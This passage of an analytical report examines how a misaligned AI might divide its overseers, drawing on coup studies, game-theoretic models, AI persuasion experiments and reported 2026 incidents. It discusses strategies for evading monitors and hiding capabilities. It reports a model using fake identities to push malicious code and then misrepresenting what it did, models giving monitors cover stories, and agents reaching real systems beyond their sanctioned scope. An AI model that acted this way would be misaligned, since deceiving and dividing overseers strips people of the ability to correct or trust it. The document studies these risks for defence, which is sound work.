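*Divide and Conquer* (Posner, Spier and Vermeule, 2010) uses two standard games to sort the several mechanisms that the phrase covers. A stag hunt is a coordination problem, like the one facing the two companies that each wanted a joint pause. In a repeated prisoners' dilemma, each person could gain in the short run by letting the others down, but cooperates only for the sake of future dealings.

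Doubt alone can end cooperation in a stag hunt, while in a prisoners' dilemma a large enough reward can end it even when nobody has doubts. A misaligned AI system would probably find it easier to spread doubt than to offer rewards. If so, it would rely mainly on doubt, which seems to have mattered less in stopping coups, since De Bruin found that rival forces resisted mostly because they stood to lose.

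### The need for a competent army

A ruler who divides an army too thoroughly may lose a war. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, shows how this risk can restrain even a ruler obsessed with coups. During the war with Iran, Saddam Hussein came to see the threats he faced differently and changed his policies on promotion, training, command and information. In the later years of the war, the army fought quite effectively. His view changed again after the war, which helps explain why the army performed badly in 1991 and 2003. Talmadge uses this single case to develop a theory, not to test one.

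A strong foreign enemy may also make it safer for a ruler to have a capable army. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) points out that officers who overthrow the government would then have to defeat the enemy themselves, which gives them a reason to stay loyal.

In *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, Paine (2022) doubts that rulers often put competence first. An army can betray a ruler by standing aside during an uprising as well as by staging a coup. Competent armies often survive a change of regime, so they have little reason to save the old one. In Paine's account, a ruler can count on a competent army only against a radical movement that threatens everyone in the regime's elite. The need for a good army therefore limits how far rulers divide their forces, but for many rulers only weakly.

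Conquerors face a similar limit. According to research described on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, a conqueror does better by turning a society's groups against one another if they are already divided, but would generally prefer a united population.

A misaligned AI system has no comparable reason for restraint, because it doesn't need testers who can find faults or regulators who can enforce rules. This is the main way its case is worse than a ruler's. It may need engineers and power stations for a long time, but both can keep working while the overseers quarrel.

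An AI that turns its overseers against one another might still need overseers whom others believe. A regulator who thinks a company's testers are incompetent may refuse to allow a product they have approved. An AI that seeks wider use could therefore gain more from overseers who are trusted but mistaken than from overseers whom nobody trusts.

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, models this kind of dependence for humanity as a whole. People and an AI divide a fixed amount of resources, and people need a share *x* to be as well off as they were before AI. The AI could produce a fraction *θ* of its full output without human help. If the two sides fail to agree, people can impose a cost on the AI equal to a fraction *γ* of that output. An AI that cares nothing for people will accept a deal that leaves them better off than before only if

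x < 1 − θ + γ.

Suppose people need 30% of the resources. If an AI could produce only 40% of its output alone, it would depend on them for the other 60%, so the condition would hold even if they could impose no loss on it. If it could produce 90% alone and people could impose a loss of 5%, the right side would be 10% plus 5%, or 15%, and the condition would fail.

Overseers who can jointly shut down a system contribute to *γ*. Dividing them reduces *γ*, because the system loses nothing if they cannot agree to shut it down. Mohseni assumes that AI systems will depend less on people as they become more capable, and recommends tracking how much of the labour, chips and power they use still depends on people.

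### Human checks that AI could remove

Automation could free human rulers from the same dependence. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research institute Forethought, examines how people could use AI to seize power. It argues that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to obey illegal or unethical orders has been a crucial check on power. A leader who replaced them with AI systems loyal only to that leader would escape this check. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) adds that a government cannot treat its security forces, or the people they come from, too badly, because the forces could overthrow it or let others do so. Automating those forces would reduce that risk to the government.

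Something similar could happen inside an AI company. Forethought describes a chief executive who replaces staff with obedient AI systems and orders them to make the next generation secretly loyal to the executive, with no employees there to notice. Replacing staff removes overseers instead of dividing them, but it could also reduce the drawbacks of division, since a leader with automated forces can let the remaining officers become less effective.

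Forethought notes that if the AI systems were secretly misaligned, the leader's coup might succeed only until the systems took power themselves.

Forethought recommends that companies share advanced AI with several independent groups and that governments buy military AI from more than one provider. Both measures would leave more people able to resist a coup, but those people would still need to believe one another's warnings and respond in time. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, suggests in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a plotter might need only 10% of a country's military AI systems if the other 90% did nothing during the crisis.

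In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) apply coup-proofing in the opposite direction by having AI systems check one another so that they cannot easily unite against people.

### What overseers can do that officers cannot

Davidson also explains how a minority of soldiers can take over a country, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Most soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters capture the radio station and announce that they have already won. Two thirds of the army may prefer the old leader and still give in, because it is dangerous for them to meet and find out how many agree.

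An AI's overseers are usually much freer to compare notes than people under a ruler are. A tester and a regulator may have to respect confidentiality agreements, but neither risks prison for asking what the other has seen. If an AI system gave different accounts to different teams, any two teams could discover it by comparing them. Five teams make ten pairs. If each pair independently had a 10% chance of comparing accounts, the chance that at least one would is about 65%, compared with 10% for two teams. They would have to compare the original messages, though, because two summaries by the same system could agree and both be wrong.

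Overseers can also replace an AI system. Officers who move against a ruler may be executed if they fail, so they need to be confident of success. A company that withdraws a model can go back to an older one while it investigates, and it can act on weaker evidence because a mistake usually means only lost time and revenue. Replacement helps less if the new model comes from the same training methods and has the same fault, or if so many customers depend on the old one that nobody wants to withdraw it.

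Records are another advantage for an AI's overseers. A ruler can tell two generals different things in private without anyone else finding out. A company can store everything a model writes to each team and, in many cases, run the model again to see how it responds. The CIA officers who investigated one another during the mole hunt had no comparable tools.

Large companies may have too many records for people to read, so they might use AI systems to search the records. Mohseni's model suggests that it can be risky to draw the monitors from the same population of systems they monitor. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of resources to people and misaligned ones keep everything. When nearly all the monitors are aligned, they catch half of the misaligned systems, and each system caught loses 80% of its resources. A misaligned system's expected loss is then 40%, which is more than the 20% it gains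 by keeping everything, so misaligned systems die out.

However, as misaligned systems become more common among the monitors, the monitors catch fewer of them. In this example, misaligned systems take over once they make up more than half of the population. Mohseni therefore recommends using monitors from outside the population.

### Would direct deception be simpler?

An AI that can fool its testers does not need to discredit them. Mohseni also shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, every highly capable AI gains by hiding its abilities, provided such AIs are not too common and the expected loss from hiding is small enough. This includes aligned AIs, so overseers who discover the concealment could reasonably disagree about what it means.

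Deception becomes harder when several overseers check a system in different ways. If five overseers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a fault, all five would miss it only 17% of the time. Once one of them notices, deceiving the others may no longer be enough, but the system could still avoid a pause if they distrust the one who found the fault. Turning overseers against one another is therefore most plausible as a fallback, after the system has failed to deceive at least one of them.

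*Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar argument about checks that combine different AI models. Variety makes it harder for a single failure to pass unnoticed and harder to arrange a coordinated one, but it helps much less if the models share a hidden weakness or rely on the same tool. Deceiving overseers who share a blind spot is still simpler than turning them against one another, but trust between overseers becomes a more important weakness when they are independent.

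### Overseers who divide themselves

People can distrust each other without an AI system causing it. Rendall and colleagues write that many Americans came to believe their country was in a race with China to build artificial general intelligence. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, although Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear determined to race. Governments can count missiles more easily than they can measure AI capabilities, so each may misjudge how far ahead the other is.

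Competition can also weaken people without any hostility between them or any effort by the AI to divide them. In Mohseni's model, if several identical groups can supply what an AI needs, they undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had with no agreement.

An AI system could make a difference even if its overseers would have fallen out anyway, because an outsider can exploit a division it did not create. When Hernán Cortés marched on the Aztec capital in 1519, local people warned him not to trust the vassals of its ruler, Moctezuma. In a letter reproduced in *Cortes Thrilled to Learn of Divisions and Conflicts in Mexico*, he wrote that he was pleased to see the two groups at odds because it would make them easier to subdue.

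Kokotajlo (2020) used such conquests as precedents for a takeover by AI. One was the campaign of Afonso de Albuquerque, a Portuguese commander who usually had about a thousand European soldiers and faced much larger forces. Local conflicts brought him allies who were crucial to seizing ports around the Indian Ocean. These examples show that a small outside force can benefit from existing rivalries, but they are weak evidence of how often this works, because conquerors who tried it and failed are less famous.

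An outsider could also prolong a conflict that would otherwise have ended. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *Cycles of Distrust*, one group mistakes another's action for hostility and retaliates, and the conflict grows. Eventually both sides realise that it could easily have begun by mistake, and one of them tries a friendly act. If a misaligned AI kept causing new incidents, the groups would have less reason to think the conflict began by mistake.

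Ordinary rivalry is common, and nobody has shown that an AI system has deliberately divided its overseers, so overseers investigating a quarrel should normally look for an ordinary cause first. They can start repairing the damage before they know the cause, for example by letting both teams examine the original evidence.

### The risk of drawing attention

A quarrel between a company and its regulator may lead both to look more closely at the AI involved. If they discovered that the AI had provoked the quarrel, they might trust each other more, much as a government gains confidence in moderates who stop an attack.

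Researchers disagree about how often coercion divides the states it targets. According to the political scientist Izumikawa, Crawford claims that coercion brings the targets closer together and that rewards work better. Izumikawa doubts this because of historical counterexamples, and argues that states usually prefer rewards but turn to coercion when they see a grave threat. An AI about to lose its position might likewise take risks it would otherwise avoid.

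The objection is weaker when each incident looks like a private dispute. *First They Came for the Others* (Che, Huang and Lim, 2026) models an attacker who strikes one target while others watch. The bystanders must judge whether the attack comes from a local grievance or is the start of a wider campaign. If a local grievance seems more likely, they stay out, and the isolated victim surrenders. Even perfectly rational bystanders can mistake the start of a campaign for a local grievance.

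In the model, a ruler can divide people more easily when the bystanders' fates are less closely linked to the victim's. This matters for AI oversight because a regulator may lose nothing when a company's tester loses credibility. The regulator may treat it as a personnel matter and never ask whether the tester was right. Che and colleagues also study how treaty commitments change the bystanders' reasoning. Overseers could make a modest commitment of this kind by agreeing in advance that whenever one of them loses confidence in another's reports, someone outside the dispute will check the disputed finding.

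## What AI systems have been shown to do to people's beliefs and trust

To divide its overseers, an AI system would mainly have to change what they believe about one another. Detailed studies have found that AI systems are very good at persuading people in open conversation, but covert persuasion has worked far less well. Most of the experiments concern opinions on policy, not trust between particular people.

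### Persuasion in open conversation

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested AI systems against talented or professional human persuaders. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the main design, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a person or an AI system for about 14 minutes, and then rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The best human persuaders competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters helped choose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research.

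| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned for coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters still lost after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place.

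The AI was also better than human canvassers at raising money. In another experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers with professional fundraising experience increased the average gift by 6.6 pence compared with the control group, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizable effects on political behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues note earlier evidence that a chatbot's effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, so an overseer whose opinion changes will not necessarily decide differently.

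The AI seems to have won by writing more. It averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across all the persuaders, the number of claims predicted the persuasive effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was making things up.

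Reviewers who receive 37 claims about a disputed test result will not check them all. A company could reduce the advantage an AI system gains from making so many claims by limiting how much the system may write when its overseers disagree. Expertise offers only modest protection, since the AI led human persuaders by 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 points among those who knew less.

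When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. An AI system trying to keep two teams divided would therefore probably have to repeat itself, which would give the teams more chances to notice.

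### Covert persuasion over eight weeks

An overseer who hears an open argument knows that someone is trying to persuade them. To avoid notice, an AI system would have to slip its views into ordinary work, and Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something close to that. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

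- a chatbot that covertly argued against the person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally
- an unmodified chatbot
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

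If each member of a five-person committee of overseers independently had a 1% chance of changing sides, at least one would do so about 5% of the time. If each had a 21% chance, at least one would do so about 69% of the time. The most effective method is also the one that overseers are most likely to recognise and can most easily find in the records.

A small effect could still matter where trust is barely sufficient. The managers in the earlier example paused a flagged system only if their trust in the reviewer was at least about 90%, so a fall from 90% to 89% would change their decision. The experiment may also understate a system's influence at work, because the chatbot had to wait for people to bring up one economic policy, whereas two teams that share a product mention each other often. People may also hold weaker opinions about a new colleague than about economic policy.

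Persuasion by AI has been hard to find outside experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the persuasive power AI systems show in studies has not carried over to the real world. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also expects real influence to be harder to achieve than the experiments suggest. One obstacle is that few voters will spend 14 minutes reading a chatbot's case for a policy. This obstacle is weaker inside an AI company, where staff read the system's output all day for work.

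### Doubt about beliefs and trust in people

To keep someone from acting on a warning, an AI system would only need to make them unsure of it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes conversations in which an AI tried to strengthen or weaken people's views on subjects such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their beliefs for up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could raise it. If people's opinions of their colleagues changed in the same way, an AI could damage a reviewer's reputation more easily than restore it.

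Suspicion of a colleague can also resemble belief in a conspiracy, as it did during the CIA's mole hunt. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about with an AI. The AI substantially increased belief in the theory when instructed to promote it, and substantially reduced belief when instructed to argue against it. People who talked to an AI promoting the theory rated it as more informative and came away trusting AI more.

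Later corrections, however, undid the increase in belief. Telling the models to give only accurate information made them much less effective at promoting the theories. One model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. But the participants had discussed the theories in only one conversation, whereas Angleton, the CIA's counterintelligence chief, had built a career on his theory and resisted correction for years.

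Persuading people about an issue does not necessarily change how they treat those who disagree. Argyle and colleagues (2025) tested four kinds of persuasive AI messages, all of which changed political attitudes. The messages had weaker and less consistent effects on democratic reciprocity, roughly the respect people show their political opponents. Because the messages made some people's views more moderate, the experiment is weak evidence about whether an AI could make opponents treat each other worse. The results are still a reason not to assume that a system able to change opinions on housing policy could change a regulator's opinion of a tester just as easily.

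None of these experiments measured whether people still believed a colleague's reports after an AI had described them. Researchers could test this with pairs of volunteers who review a product with a known fault and see each other's reports only through an AI's summaries. Some pairs would get accurate summaries and others unflattering ones, and the researchers would count how often volunteers in each group acted on a partner's true warning.

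### Fake accounts in a July 2026 test

In the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI what to argue. During a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, an AI tried to deceive real people without being told to. The test measured how well seven models could attack a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, an AI agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

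In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a public software project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them for approval. An outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model called the problem an honest mistake, pretended to have fixed it and tried to add the code again. The maintainers never accepted it, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

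The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off their developers' safeguards against cyberattacks. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the task look impossible by permitted means, though AISI says the model misbehaved in some runs without that fault. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

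The maintainer was in much the same position as an overseer deciding whether to believe a warning. The model tried to counter the warning by disputing it and by making its own side appear to have more supporters. This was deception, but AISI's report describes no attempt to turn the maintainer against the person who gave the warning. The warning also went straight from the outsider who noticed the fault to someone who could reject the code without anyone else's agreement. Even so, AISI judged that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

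The false identities would be more dangerous to a larger group. An overseer will normally take a complaint about a colleague more seriously if it comes from four people rather than one, but if an AI system controls all four accounts, the complaints have only one source.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI later replayed the case in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They added information to the model's summary of its earlier work and let it continue. With 16 additions indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample. When asked separately, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was not allowed. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 samples. Of the six other models they tested, all except Claude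 Opus 5.5 also often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said it would do harm.

A gap like this between what a model says and what it does could set overseers against one another even if the model had no such aim. One team might interview the model and report that it understands its limits, while another watches it work and reports that it ignores them. Both reports would be accurate, but each team might conclude that the other was careless.

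AISI and Anthropic both found that newer models attacked far less often, but they disagreed about why. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that better training may have contributed, while AISI could not rule out that the models had realised they were in a test. They had shared their findings, and researchers on both sides had read the same unredacted transcripts. AISI was also giving the evaluation group METR access for an independent review. The two organisations could therefore dispute the explanation without doubting each other's account of what happened.

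The behaviour isn't confined to Anthropic's models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that this OpenAI model carried out similar attacks more often than two of its predecessors, though only in simulation.

### Fakes and the rejection of genuine evidence

Once people know that a system can invent witnesses and documents, they have a reason to doubt real ones. Cristian Vaccari and Andrew Chadwick tested an early form of this problem in *Deepfakes and Disinformation* (2020) by showing people in Britain a fabricated video of Barack Obama. The video left more viewers uncertain than it fooled, and those who felt uncertain trusted news on social media less.

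A study by Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno in the *American Political Science Review* (2025) is closer to the situation of an accused party. In five experiments, more than 15,000 American adults saw reports of real political scandals, followed by the politician's response. Politicians who falsely called the story fake kept more support than those who apologised or stayed silent. These denials worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and they did not lower people's general trust in the media. The experiments took place before AI could easily produce convincing video, so video may now be easier to deny.

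Most evidence about AI systems is written, such as logs, transcripts and test reports, and this is the kind of evidence that politicians successfully denied. A product manager who wanted to ignore a finding could claim that someone had fabricated the logs, even if no AI system had forged anything. But a company can resist such a claim better than a newspaper reader can, because it can trace where its own logs came from.

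### AI systems that help groups agree

AI can also reduce division. In 2024 Michael Henry Tessler, Michiel Bakker and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, which describes a system they named the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It works with a small group in four stages:

1. Each member writes an opinion on a question of public policy.
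2. The system drafts several statements meant to represent the whole group, predicts how each member would rank them and puts forward the ones it expects to do best.
3. Members rank the statements and criticise the winner.
4. The system revises the statement in the light of the criticism, and members choose again.

More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the research. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the process. The revised statements also gave weight to minority criticisms.

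Lisa Argyle and colleagues had tried a lighter form of help in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023). They paired people who disagreed about gun control for online chats, and in some pairs an AI suggested more considerate ways for one person to phrase messages. The other person reported a better conversation and showed more respect for the opposing side, though neither person's policy views shifted systematically. The suggestions therefore improved the relationship between the two people, and divided overseers would also need to repair their relationships with one another.

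People may also be less defensive with an AI than with an opponent. According to Stanford GSB's *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?*, when participants thought an AI had written the message, they were more willing to share and look for counterarguments and felt less animosity towards the other side. This openness could help a mediator, but it might equally lead people to accept an AI's biased account of another team.

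These results come from members of the public discussing politics, with no budget or product at stake. Two teams fighting over who controls a launch have a conflict of interest that better wording won't remove. Overseers also need to agree on the right answer. If four reviewers think a system is safe and a fifth has found a serious fault, a statement that all five can accept may obscure the fifth reviewer's warning.

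An AI mediator that can predict which wording will bring people together could probably also predict which wording would drive them apart. Overseers should therefore not use the system they are judging as their mediator.

### Which abilities researchers have observed

| Ability | Status | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Change opinions in an open conversation | Shown | AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers |
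| Make people less sure of their beliefs | Shown for political views | The effect lasted up to 21 days |
| Try to deceive real people without instructions to do so | Shown under permissive test conditions | Mythos 5 invented identities to press a maintainer |
| Change opinions covertly | Partly shown | Eight weeks produced a shift of about 1 point |
| Keep opinions changed for months | Partly shown | About a seventh of the effect remained |
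| Cause people to reject genuine evidence | Partly shown | False denials worked against written reports, but they came from politicians |
| Help divided people to agree | Partly shown | Groups agreed more on policy, but had little at stake |
| Make one overseer disbelieve another's true warning | Not shown | The persuasion experiments measured other outcomes |
| Divide overseers on purpose to avoid a restriction | Not shown | Mythos 5 was trying to complete its task |

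## Existing distrust among review teams, companies and governments

Many overseers of AI already distrust one another. In the autumn of 2026, safety researchers left leading AI companies in protest, a mathematician accused OpenAI of taking up his method, and European regulators prepared to investigate both OpenAI and Anthropic. No evidence suggests that an AI system provoked any of these disputes to weaken oversight. In several of them, AI systems were the subject of the argument or a tool that one side used.

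Some of this distrust is justified because it matches how reliable the sender has been, or how much the sender gains from being believed. Distrust is harmful when it stops an overseer from acting on a true warning. The same doubt can be both justified and harmful, as with the managers in the earlier example who had met too many self-serving reviewers. To spot harmful distrust before an accident, it helps to ask what evidence would change the overseer's mind. For example, a regulator who asks for a company's logs is easier to persuade than one who would dismiss the logs too.

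### Safety staff and executives

Inside a company, executives and product managers have to believe safety staff who report that a model is dangerous. Safety staff have little reason to make such a report unless they believe executives will act on it.

Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 after three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon considered the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that researchers who see the hazards carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade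 above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also judged current models to be low-risk, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

Coxon and Hubinger agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic. The company was not ignoring its testers. If Coxon and Hubinger's colleagues also agree about the danger, better reporting inside the company would change little. The obstacle comes later, when someone has to agree to stop while a competitor continues.

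David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an October essay in *The Atlantic*, he wrote that his former colleagues worked hard and tried to make good choices, but that the company was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. In NPR's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he told Scott Simon that the "culture is broken". He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear power plants, where layers of backup keep one person's mistake from causing a disaster.

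*OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) includes OpenAI's reply. The company said it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models. That same week it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had failed its own safety tests. In that case a warning reached people who could act on it, and they gave up a launch in response. This counts against the idea that OpenAI's executives simply ignore bad news, though one case doesn't refute Robinson, who was describing how the company usually works.

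Current employees of the companies have similar doubts. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios article based on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported that many employees at the two companies no longer believe anyone can safely release the strongest internal models. Some think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees with direct knowledge of the models feared that executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

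An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even when this was costly. The article cannot show how common the employees' fears are, because its sources are anonymous and contented employees have less reason to talk to a reporter. But even a few fearful employees matter if they include the people best placed to notice a fault.

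OpenAI has had its own reasons to distrust safety staff. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (1 October 2026) quotes the company accusing three researchers of "breaking the trust essential to our work". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that all three worked on safety and had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. Without knowing what they shared, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI punished a leak of trade secrets, an attempt to raise an alarm, or both.

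The confidentiality rule protects oversight as well as profits, because a company that could not enforce it would tell its safety staff less. But enforcing it can have an effect the company does not intend. Colleagues who saw three safety researchers leave in this way may also avoid legitimate contact with outsiders.

On 8 October the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Public departures give outsiders some information, but they also leave fewer people inside to give a warning. Suppose four members of a safety team each have an independent 30% chance of spotting a particular fault and insisting on a response. The chance that at least one of them does so is 76%. If two of them resign, it falls to 51%.

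The people who stay may also find it harder to convince anyone. Outsiders may suspect that they have come to accept the company's conduct, while managers may suspect that anyone who complains is about to leave. But a researcher whose warnings never lead to action protects nobody by staying, and the company can point to that person as proof that it takes safety seriously. Whether resigning helps therefore depends mostly on whether managers still listen, which is hard for outsiders to judge.

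Dismissing a true warning harms a company most when only its own staff use the model, because no customer or independent researcher can find the fault. Stix and colleagues describe how a company could unknowingly let a scheming system automate its research, or even replace its safety researchers, while the system gained access to ever more resources. According to Mills, people at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If the companies did, their employees would be almost the only people who could give a warning.

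### One AI system between colleagues

Colleagues increasingly learn about one another's work through AI. An engineer uses a model to write code, a reviewer uses one to examine the code, and a manager reads a model's summary of their work. If all three use the same model, people who are supposed to check one another depend on a single source.

Anthropic encountered a version of this problem while investigating its own models. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such incidents after scanning about 141,000 transcripts. It wanted to publish quickly and relied on AI agents for the search, which missed a set of transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment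 assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while collecting material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent one minute on each would need about 77 working years, so the company could not practically have reviewed them all without AI. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

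Finding all four again is only modest evidence that the scan works. A scan with an independent 50% chance of catching each incident would find all four about 6% of the time, and one with an 80% chance would do so 41% of the time. The result makes it unlikely that the scan is very poor, but it could still miss a fifth of serious cases.

Anthropic attributes the original gap to the way it searched, and there is no evidence that the AI hid anything. But because one version of Claude was checking the conduct of others, the scan can do little to reassure someone who suspects Claude. The same is true of a section of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) in which Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from misaligned models. An extra reader may catch mistakes, but if Claude were misaligned, it would be a poor judge of that risk.

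Reviewers have also relied on reading models' written reasoning for signs of dangerous intent. Mills reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning altogether or give their monitors a cover story. This could damage trust between colleagues as well as trust in the model. If a reviewer approves a change because the model's reasoning looked sound, and the change causes harm, colleagues may think the reviewer was careless, even though the same reasoning would have misled them too.

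Reviewers who share a model can also come to trust each other too much. They will often reach the same opinion, and each may take this as a sign of the other's good judgement. Some distrust of a colleague's AI-assisted report is therefore justified, even if the colleague is honest and capable. A reviewer can fairly ask which parts the colleague checked personally without implying an accusation.

### Rival companies

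When a company finds a dangerous fault in its own model, models that others trained in a similar way may have it too. Competitors who believe the finding can look for the fault in theirs. But they may doubt it, because they know that a company that has fallen behind would benefit if everyone else paused, and that a company in the lead might like rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

The leaders of the two companies publicly agree about the danger. Constantin reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow down and that OpenAI's Sam Altman has backed the plan. This agreement helps less than it seems to, because a company risks little by endorsing a slowdown compared with pausing first. Companies in the position Coxon described already believe the risk is real, but they need to know what the others will do.

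A dispute over a mathematical proof has given researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic another reason for caution. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool over the preceding two months could not have influenced its model. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) and KDnuggets' *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (2026) cover the dispute.

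A computer checked the proof, so people can accept it without trusting OpenAI. But the two sides disagree about where the idea came from, which no proof checker can settle. OpenAI's records might help, but OpenAI controls them, so Buckmaster would have to trust the company to produce everything relevant. Competitors usually face a similar problem with safety findings. A company that hears a rival's model deceives its testers cannot verify the claim with a proof checker, so it has to judge the people who did the testing.

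An AI system was involved on both sides of this dispute, since a mathematician working with someone at Anthropic was also typing prompts into OpenAI's tool. There is no evidence that the tool did anything to cause the quarrel. Researchers can reasonably be careful about what they enter into a competitor's product, but it would be harmful if they also stopped sharing early safety results with anyone connected to the other company.

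Three months later the same two companies acted together after finding weaknesses in cryptography and telling the US government about them. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026). On 5 December the companies published *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026), which announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

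The statement is good evidence that commercial rivals can respond jointly to a danger while arguing about something else, but weaker evidence that they could agree to pause a model. Both companies had worked on cryptography, so neither depended entirely on the other's account. A company also loses much less by restricting access to a finding than by withdrawing a product while a competitor continues to sell one.

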